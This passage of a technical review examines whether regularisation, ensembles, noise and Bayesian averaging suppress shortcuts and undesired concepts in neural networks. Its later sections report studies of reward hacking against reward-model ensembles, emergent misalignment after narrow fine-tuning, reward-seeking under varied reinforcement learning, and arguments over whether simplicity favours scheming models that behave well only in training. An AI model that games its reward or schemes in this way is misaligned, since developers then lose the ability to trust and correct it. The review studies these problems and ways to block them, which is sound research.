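| With a penalty on steep responses | 98.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 32 networks with a diversity penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Only one cue informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

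All 32 ordinary networks relied on the digit alone, so averaging them could not have weakened this shortcut. Dropout helped only slightly, and the penalty on steep responses, which has an effect similar to small input noise, didn't help.

The diversity penalty worked much better. For every pair of networks $i$ and $j$, it adds

$$\lambda\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

to the loss, where $h_k$ is the input for training example $k$ and $\nabla g_i$ is the gradient of network $i$'s highest score. The dot product is large when two networks respond to the same parts of the input in the same way, so the penalty pushes them towards different cues.

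Someone then has to choose which network to use, because the training data don't show which cue is intended. Averaging all the networks would bring the shortcut back, but it can still improve accuracy. On a task of recognising activities in unfamiliar places, an average of 64 diverse networks reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for an ordinary ensemble. On a test with art paintings, however, both reached 84.6%.

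*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method that trains one network with several output heads. Each head must fit the labelled data, and training also makes the heads' predictions as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could give the opposite of another's answers while relying on the same cue. After training, a few new labels, 16 by default, determine which head to keep.

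Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds in which every waterbird in the training set had water behind it and every landbird had land behind it. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, Teney and colleagues' method 33.4%, and DivDis 82.4%. Using the new labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, so the labels don't explain the gain.

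The comparison may be unfair to Teney and colleagues' method, which had only two members here but had worked better with dozens. DivDis also needs unlabelled pictures in which bird and background don't always match, because otherwise training doesn't push the heads to separate the two cues. On a less extreme task with photographs of faces, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while a rival tuned with group labels reached 81.1%.

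Adding more heads alone is unlikely to produce this variety. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) warns that heads trained on the same labels and the same frozen network can learn similar functions even if their weights differ.

### Shared errors in reward models

Developers often train language models to get high scores from a reward model, a network that scores responses. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. The language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. Averaging several reward models should reduce this if they make different errors.

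In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they pretrained five language models from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. They compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining to ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

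Ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately. In one test, the largest reward models selected the best of several summaries, and a still larger reward model compared the selected summary with one from the original language model. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors. Evaluation with a separate language model showed more reward hacking.

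Some errors remained in every ensemble. Only about 8% of the responses in the human preference data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Averaging didn't remove these changes because every network in the ensemble rewarded them.

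Models from different developers share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

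Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit mathematically. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of the original variance, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 50%. Real correlations may be higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 models that estimated quantities, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme cases. By the same formula, averaging 15 models with a correlation of 0.65 reduces variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones.

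Optimising for the ensemble's score then favours responses that the ensemble still overrates. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of $K$ responses, Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how much the ensemble overrates the winner grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it by about 73%. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a set of plausible rewards instead of an average, but this can prevent a particular hack only if some reward in the set penalises it.

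Disagreement between reward models doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates a response by the same amount, the response gets the same scores as one that really is that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, developers can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone. Developers therefore need an outside check whose errors have a different source, such as a program that verifies the answer.

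## Are undesired concepts complex and fragile, or simple and stable?

Some undesired concepts, notably those that memorise individual training examples, are complex and fragile. But shortcuts are often simpler and more stable under noise than the concepts a developer wants, and there are signs that some harmful strategies in language models are too. Methods that favour simple, robust concepts can therefore strengthen the undesired concepts that cause the most concern.

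For the image networks in this section, "concept" means an input cue that a network uses. For language models, it means a strategy or a goal, which need not match any single interactive concept or internal feature.

### What suppression has to assume

Each uncertainty-aware method imposes some cost on a concept, such as extra variance under noise or extra weight. The concept also has a benefit, which is how much it lowers the training loss. If concepts don't affect each other, a method of strength $\lambda$ removes a concept when $\lambda$ times its cost $C$ exceeds its benefit $B$. To remove an undesired concept $u$ and keep a desired concept $d$, a developer needs

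$$\frac{C_u}{B_u} > \frac{C_d}{B_d}$$

Complexity and sensitivity to noise both raise $C$. Deliberately suppressing undesired concepts relies on the premise that they have a higher $C$, relative to their benefit, than desired ones.

In the earlier chest X-ray example, with invented numbers, the hospital stamp lowers the loss by 30 and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, while the warning that depends on four conditions lowers the loss by 5 and adds $4\lambda$. The warning disappears once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25, but the stamp remains until $\lambda$ exceeds 30, so no value of $\lambda$ removes the stamp and keeps the warning.

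### Memorised examples fit the premise

A concept that memorises one training example has little benefit, because it lowers the loss on that example only. It also needs many conditions to single out that example. If each condition holds in half of all inputs, independently of the others, $k$ conditions all hold in one input out of $2^k$, so singling out one example among 50,000 takes about 16 conditions. This helps to explain why image classifiers used interactions of much higher order for mislabelled images than for others, and why input dropout reduced the false interactions that small networks found in pure noise.

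These methods separate patterns by how often they occur, not by whether they are true. A real medical rule that applies to three patients in 50,000 improves the fit to the training data about as much, relative to the complexity it adds, as a coincidence that fits three patients.

### Networks prefer the simplest cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew how simple each cue was. They counted a cue as simpler if its decision boundary had fewer linear pieces. In one dataset, each input consists of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. The simplest cue is a number that is negative for one class and positive for the other. Each of the other 49 numbers has a range split into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four boundaries instead of one.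 Order would not distinguish the cues, because each depends on a single number until a random rotation mixes all 50.

Shah and colleagues tested which cues a trained network used by shuffling cues between examples, which breaks their link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex cues had no effect. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and even with 249 complex cues. Without the simple cue, however, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

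They found the same pattern in images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers, with roughly 3 to 25 million weights, relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Uncertainty-aware methods did not help. In small networks trained on the artificial data, neither L2 penalties nor dropout made any difference, though the dropout rates were only 5% and 10%. Ensembles still ignored every complex cue, much as Teney and colleagues later found with their four-picture images.

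The effect of Gaussian noise is harder to predict. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on every number would make the simple cue indicate the wrong class about 4% of the time and a single five-band cue about 28% of the time, so it favours the simple cue over any one of its rivals. But a majority vote of all 49 complex cues would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, so the most robust classifier would use them all. In principle, strong noise could push a network towards that solution. When Shah and colleagues tried adversarial training, which exerts a similar pressure, the networks still ignored the complex cues.

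Relying on a single cue also makes a network easy to attack. When Shah and colleagues searched for one small change that would fool a network on most inputs, 99.6% of the change was to the simple cue.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue uninformative for 10% of examples, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and left the complex cues perfect. Networks with roughly 5,000 to 100,000 weights reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only about 94% to 95% on new data. They had relied on the simple cue and memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a complex cue that would have explained them. Suppressing memorisation might help here, because the unexplained examples would keep producing errors that a complex cue could remove. The researchers searched over several training settings, including the strength of weight decay, and found none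 that achieved this.

These datasets are artificial, with a sharp gap between simple and complex cues, but the result has theoretical support. Shah and colleagues proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined simplicity bias for such networks and established that they have it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. When a dataset contains equal numbers from two groups, a model may still perform worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it.

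### Bayesian averaging can add fragile responses

Exact Bayesian inference has a different problem with inputs that never vary in training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues wrote *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) to explain a surprising earlier result. They had used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of a ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. On heavily pixelated images that people could still recognise, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

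The corner pixels of the MNIST digits illustrate the cause. They are black in every training image, so their value is always zero. Let $w$ be a weight on such a pixel and $w'$ all the other weights. Since $w$ is always multiplied by zero, the probability of the data doesn't depend on it, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w, w' \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w')\,p(w')\,p(w)$$

The posterior for $w$ is the same as the prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights on the corner pixels, which affect the output only when a test image has a bright corner. An L2 penalty, by contrast, pushes $w$ to zero, because any other value increases the penalty without improving the fit to the training data.

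The random weights can have a large effect. Izmailov and colleagues used a Gaussian prior with variance 0.01. If 100 of these pixels rise from 0 to 1, the total input to each neuron in the first hidden layer shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.

Averaging over many networks cancelled such shifts for the linear model $y = x_1 + c\,x_2$, and Izmailov and colleagues confirm that linear models are safe. A ReLU neuron, however, sets negative totals to zero and keeps positive ones, so the shifts cancel before the ReLU but not after it.

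The same argument applies to any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in training, such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels that always have the same value. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The ordinary network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian one was not. The problem is worse with less data, because more directions happen to stay constant. With 50 training images, the Bayesian network scored 53.4% and the ordinary one 66.4%, but with 1,000 images they were level.

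These responses are undesired and fragile, but Bayesian inference doesn't remove them, because fragility affects training only if it raises the training loss. Input noise would make these responses raise the loss, which is why it cleaned up the edge pixels in the bilinear digit classifier. Ensembles, dropout and mean-field networks also performed better on changed images than the more exact method did, which is another reason not to treat these approximations as weaker versions of Bayesian inference.

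As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that allows first-layer weights little variation in directions where the training images hardly vary. It made Bayesian networks about as robust as ensembles in several tests. They also tried it on digit images with a shortcut, ten added pixels that revealed the class during training but not in the test. The fully connected networks had about 270,000 weights and the convolutional ones about 62,000.

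| Method | Accuracy, fully connected | Accuracy, convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Bayesian, new prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

Bayesian averaging reduced the damage from this shortcut, which counts against the claim that it always makes undesired concepts worse. The ensemble did better still in the convolutional network, presumably because its members relied on the added pixels to different degrees. The new prior gave no improvement, because the added pixels vary strongly in training and the prior therefore allows large weights on them. A remedy for responses that training never tests can leave a shortcut untouched, since a shortcut is among the patterns the data support most strongly.

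### Broad misbehaviour may be easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour

Language models provide a harder test, because the undesired concept can be a general way of behaving. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

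The model could also have fitted the training data with a narrower solution, giving bad advice in one field and behaving well everywhere else. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. If efficiency has the same meaning as in the work on grokking, a weight penalty would favour the general solution. If stability means that the behaviour survives small changes to the weights, weight noise would favour it too. Both methods would then make the misbehaviour broader.

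In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. None produced clearly better behaviour elsewhere with a similar or lower training loss. The largest apparent exception shrank steadily as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that it was due to chance.

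This is modest evidence that the narrow solution is hard to find. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and a learning-rate schedule does not specifically discourage the general solution. Some of the broad misbehaviour may also come from forgetting earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

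*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the model learns anything as general as an evil character. Before fine-tuning six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in each model's activations. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models instructed to act evil but not fine-tuned showed no such consistent pattern.

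The form of the data mattered as well. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also extracted the direction in each fine-tuned model's activations that was most associated with misalignment. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04). In the version trained on medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction from insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

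The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how predictable single answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the best layer for each model. The finding about directions is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that fine-tuning on different data can produce similar behaviour through different undesired concepts.

This is compatible with the claim about efficiency and stability, because a solution that spreads well beyond its training topic, but weakens with distance, can still be easier to learn than one confined to that topic. Li and colleagues rule out, at least for these models, a single shared concept that a developer could remove everywhere.

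Li and colleagues also tested how sensitive the behaviour is to the wording of a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed how harmful the answers were, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. The misbehaviour may therefore be fragile when the input changes, even if it is stable when the weights change. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because each of the 200 altered versions of a question received only 30 answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 points and the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest averages, chance alone would produce a spread of about 40 points. But Li and colleagues could partly predict the changes from the model's activations before fine-tuning, so the changes were not all due to chance.

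### Varied training and reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely, spreads strategies for a reason that has little to do with simplicity. The Price equation from evolutionary biology describes it. Let $z$ be how strongly a response shows some trait, and $w$ the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that response, which averages 1. The average trait then changes by

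$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

The covariance is the effect of selection. A trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany high reward, whether or not it causes the reward. The last term covers changes in the trait within a given response.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on internal features while a model learned to solve school mathematics problems. To isolate selection, it measured features at layer 12 and trained only the later layers, so the features of a given text could not change. The equation accurately predicted changes in the features' average strength. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated the direction of its change but not the full course. The selection term does not include complexity or sensitivity to noise, so a complex undesired trait can spread if it correlates with success.

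This matters for reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that more varied reinforcement learning, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, too, reward-seeking that is very rare at first can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

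A simple calculation gives a boundary of this kind. Suppose a model chooses between a general strategy that succeeds everywhere, a special strategy that succeeds in only one environment, and a default that fails. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, a rare successful strategy with probability $p$ grows at a rate of about $p^2$, so it takes off after roughly $1/p$ units of training. The general strategy learns from all the training, but with $E$ environments each special strategy learns from only a fraction $1/E$ of it. The general strategy therefore takes off first if

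$$E > \frac{p_{\text{special}}}{p_{\text{general}}}$$

If the model starts with a 1% chance of using the right special strategy and a 0.01% chance of seeking reward, the advantage shifts to reward seeking at 100 environments. Both strategies earn full reward, and the shift doesn't depend on noise.

The same calculation applies to general strategies that developers want, such as working out what the user means and doing it, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over them. Reward-seeking gains its advantage in cases where the grader rewards something the user would not want, because only the reward-seeker gets full marks there.

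Direct evidence is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 result may be right, but it evidently doesn't hold for every model.

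### Does simplicity favour scheming?

The most serious undesired concept in this debate is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue some other goal later. No experiment has measured whether uncertainty-aware training makes scheming more or less likely. The dispute is about whether a preference for simple solutions would favour scheming.

Evan Hubinger argued in 2022 that the simplest schemer might need less information than the simplest model with the intended goal. A model that shares its developers' goal has to encode that goal, or at least a precise pointer to it. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because it can work out that behaving well in training will serve that goal.

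Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming discusses a related counting argument. On this argument, schemers can have a wide variety of goals while only a limited range of motives are benign, so schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that do well in training. *counting arguments in ai safety* notes that such arguments hold only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A looser version of the scheming argument doesn't treat all goals as equally likely and holds only that so many goals would lead to scheming that the possibility deserves real weight.

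Belrose and Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main objection is that the same argument implies that neural networks should almost never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. In practice, networks do generalise. Training does not pick functions at random, and Belrose and Pope see no reason to think that it picks goals at random.

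One reply is that engineers avoided overfitting only after years of searching for methods that worked, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This only partly answers the objection, because the random networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled already favoured simple functions before any training.

A better reply accepts that counting goals is a mistake and weights them by simplicity instead. Suppose the probability of a solution halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. Let $L$ be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal and $c$ the number needed for the reasoning that makes a schemer behave well in training. With a standard code for goals, the weights $2^{-\text{length}}$ of all possible goals add up to at most 1. So if the solutions are otherwise alike,

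$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{intended goal})} \le 2^{\,L-c}$$

The odds no longer depend on the number of possible goals. If the intended goal takes 20 bits and the scheming takes 10, schemers could be up to about 1,000 times as likely as models with the intended goal. If the goal takes 5 bits and the scheming takes 15, schemers are at least 1,000 times less likely.

The disagreement then depends on $L$ and $c$, which nobody has measured. Language models learn a lot about what people want before developers train them to act on it, so a pointer to the intended goal may be short. But a capable model already reasons about its situation and plans ahead, so $c$ may be small too. Training also doesn't have to reach the solution that simplicity favours. The six-feature network stayed at the pentagon even when the posterior put more probability on the hexagon, and a model that acquires a benign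 goal early might keep it in the same way.

However, a wrong goal can survive without deception. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Running right earns the same reward in training as seeking the coin, and the agent doesn't need to recognise a coin to do it. There is no evident reason why any of the five methods would remove this shortcut.

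Even if Hubinger is right, Bayesian training, dropout and weight penalties would not necessarily make scheming more likely. His argument measures simplicity by description length, while these methods favour models that are simple by other measures, which can rank models differently. A schemer whose goal can be stated in one line might still depend on a long chain of reasoning, in which it recognises training, predicts what the trainers want and holds back. Noise in the weights could disrupt that chain, but it could equally disrupt the long chains of reasoning that make a model useful.

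## Can the effect be aimed at a chosen concept?

Developers can aim these methods at a chosen concept, but only by adding information that identifies it, such as an annotated part of an image, a direction in the activations or a labelled set of documents. In the experiments so far, that information mostly determines which concept is affected, while the penalty, noise or dropout pushes the network to change. Even then, the concept may only weaken or move to another part of the network.

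In this section, a "concept" is a cue in the input, an internal feature, or a body of knowledge such as virology, depending on what the added information identifies.

### Three ways to aim

As normally used, the five methods can't target a chosen concept, because they act on order, weight size or sensitivity to noise, and none of these depends on what a concept means. In the chest X-ray example, no single penalty strength removed the hospital stamp and kept the complex warning. If the penalty applied only to the stamp, any strength above 30 would do both.

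A developer can restrict noise or dropout to certain inputs, neurons or training examples. By Bishop's argument, small noise on a few pixels penalises steep responses to those pixels only. A developer can also put a penalty or a narrow prior on chosen weights or directions. A third option is to supply another concept that explains the same data, preferably one that fluctuates less under noise, so that training shifts strength to it.

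How much pressure this takes depends on whether the unwanted concept has a substitute. Suppose two cues always equal 1 in training, the output should be 1, and the penalty applies only to the weight $a$ on the first cue:

$$(1-a-b)^2 + \lambda a^2$$

The lowest value is at $a=0$ and $b=1$ for every positive $\lambda$. Without the second cue, the best $a$ is $1/(1+\lambda)$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.01 leaves 99% of the concept in place. A weak but well-aimed penalty can therefore make a network switch cues, given enough training. It removes little of the knowledge that the network needs to fit the training data, which is why work on removing dangerous capabilities relies more on deleting weights.

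### Penalising the wrong part of an image

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, aimed a gradient penalty with annotations. For each training example $n$, a person marks the input variables $d$ that should not matter by setting $A_{nd}=1$, and leaves the rest at 0. Training then adds this term to the usual loss:

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

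Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The term grows when the predictions respond steeply to a marked variable.

The main test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test it was random. A network with about 41,000 weights scored 55% on the test images, but the same design scored 96% when trained and tested on plain digits. When the squares were marked, accuracy returned to the level for plain digits. Every network also had a small L2 penalty on its weights, which evidently did not stop the first one from relying on the square.

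Setting the mask $A$ to all ones separates the effect of the regulariser from that of the annotation, because the term then becomes an ordinary penalty on steep responses. Ross and colleagues did not report that version for the digits with squares, but in Teney and colleagues' test with four pictures, an untargeted penalty of this kind left the networks relying on the easiest picture. The annotation is therefore probably why the network changed cues.

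A second experiment measured how much annotation this takes. A set of tiny images could be classified perfectly using either the corner pixels or the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule. Marking the corners in about 5% of the images made them switch to the top-row rule, and 50 marked images (0.2%) were enough when every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also tried the penalty without annotations. They trained one network, marked the inputs it was most sensitive to, and trained another with the penalty applied to those inputs. One repeat was enough to produce a network that did not rely on the grey squares, but a person still has to decide which of the resulting networks uses the right cue.

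Too strong a penalty reduces accuracy to chance, and ordinary validation data can't be used to choose the right strength because they contain the same shortcut. The penalty also controls only the slope at the training images, so a larger change to a marked pixel could still affect the prediction. Nor can it separate two cues that occupy the same pixels, such as an object's shape and its texture.

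### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

In language models, an undesired concept rarely has a fixed place in the input, so developers target internal directions. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes chosen directions while a model learns a new task. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) use a penalty for a similar purpose. They want a model to learn a narrow task without the broad misbehaviour that fine-tuning on it can cause.

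They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, then used a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 to look for the features whose activity had changed most. To test whether these features affected behavior, they added each feature's direction to the original model and subtracted it from the fine-tuned one. They kept the twenty features that made the original model misbehave when added and made the fine-tuned model behave better when subtracted.

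Finally, they went back to the original model and repeated the fine-tuning with an extra penalty. For a feature whose activity $z$ rises with misbehaviour, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z - z_{\text{original}}\big)^2\right]$$

so it applies only when the feature becomes more active than in the original model. Features that fall with misbehaviour have the mirror image of this term.

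| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | none |
| 1,000 | 21% | negligible |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% of answers incoherent |

The model still gave bad financial advice, as intended. The same 20 features also worked on training data from other fields, including health advice and insecure code. At an intermediate strength, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six fields.

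This transfer is surprising because Li and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for misalignment from medical advice and from insecure code. The two results may be compatible, since Li and colleagues studied different models and extracted a single direction for each dataset, whereas 20 features can cover several directions at once. However, the transfer weakens the case that every dataset needs its own target.

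The squared penalty is ordinary regularisation, and its benefit depended on using a causal test to choose which features to penalise. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied it to random features, or to features chosen only because their activity had changed, misalignment fell only partly or not at all. Penalising any departure from the original model's outputs also gave a worse balance between safety and task performance.

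But with longer training, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing all layers above layer 20 did not prevent this. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's during text generation removed the misbehaviour, so the cause was already present at or before that layer. Training had found another way to produce the same behaviour. A new search at layer 20 found other features that could control misalignment, and penalising both sets of features kept it lower.

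### Supplying the trait from outside

Preventative steering supplies a trait during fine-tuning so that the weights learn less of it. Developers find the direction for the trait, such as a tendency to make things up, add it to the activations throughout fine-tuning, and stop adding it afterwards. Anthropic's *persona vectors* loosely compares this to a vaccine. If fitting the data requires the trait at level $t$ and the added direction supplies $\alpha$, minimising the squared error leaves only $t-\alpha$ for the weights to supply, and that amount remains once the steering stops. The method uses no noise or penalty, so its selectivity depends entirely on the direction.

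In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi tested the method while teaching a model new facts. A steering coefficient of 1.25 kept hallucination at its original level, and the model answered correctly on 79% of the new facts, compared with 93% after ordinary fine-tuning. Steering the model after training instead, to the same level of hallucination, reduced its accuracy on the new facts to 37%.

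Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found much weaker suppression in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Hallucination scores stayed above 96% at a coefficient of 1.25 and were still at least 70% at 3. This may be partly because they trained on examples of the trait itself, so $t$ was probably larger and the same $\alpha$ left more of it behind. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which compares preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning with a newer method across nine setups, found that a coefficient of 5 worked better than 1.

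The intervention also affected another concept, refusal. In the smaller Qwen model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 72% to 4%, a much larger change than in hallucination. Steering may only have undone some of the damage that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently done to the model's refusals. With sycophancy as the target, the changes in refusal were small, and their direction varied by benchmark. Each result comes from a single run, but Tang and colleagues make a good case for measuring more than the chosen trait.

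### Confining a capability to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing lets researchers choose in advance where a network will store a capability. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used the training data's labels to determine which weights each example could update. In one test, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees.

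The researchers added spare neurons to some layers. On selected words in the labelled forest stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the spare ones did more of the learning. After training, they deleted the spare neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this left the model knowing less about forest stories than filtering out the labelled ones before training did. With complete labels, filtering was more robust. The method also made the model worse on the other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers applied it to.

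The advantage with incomplete labels comes from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled examples builds useful features in the spare neurons. Those features also help predict unlabelled examples of the same kind, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. Much as in the calculation with two cues, the network already has a substitute for what it would otherwise learn, but here the developer plans to delete that substitute.

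A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed 20 words related to virology to a small group of neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the effect was not selective at first. After repair on general text and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on general web text. Some of that gap could come from the repair, which used only general text.

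Deleting neurons can harm the rest of a network because the remaining neurons have learned to work with the deleted ones. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, observed this in their own version of gradient masking and proved that it happens in a simple linear network. Their solution is to use a label to aim dropout. Each training sequence has an identifier that determines which neurons in a reserved pool are active for that sequence, and the rest of the pool is off. A repeated text always activates the same few pool neurons, so details specific to it accumulate there, while the shared neurons learn to work without those pool neurons.

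A small model's training data included 100 stories that each appeared 128 times. Switching off the whole pool raised the model's loss on those stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. Performance on new stories was about the same as with ordinary training. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between memorised and new text.

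Ghosal and colleagues also varied how consistent the identifiers were, which helps separate the identifiers' effect from dropout's. Isolation survived when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but was much weaker at 50%. With fully random identifiers, the method would be close to ordinary dropout, which tends to spread a feature over many neurons.

Newer versions of gradient routing also switch parts of the network on and off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) turns off the reserved weights on some ordinary text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module for each sensitive subject and sometimes activates a random module on ordinary text. In both methods, the labels determine what is isolated, and the switching acts like dropout.

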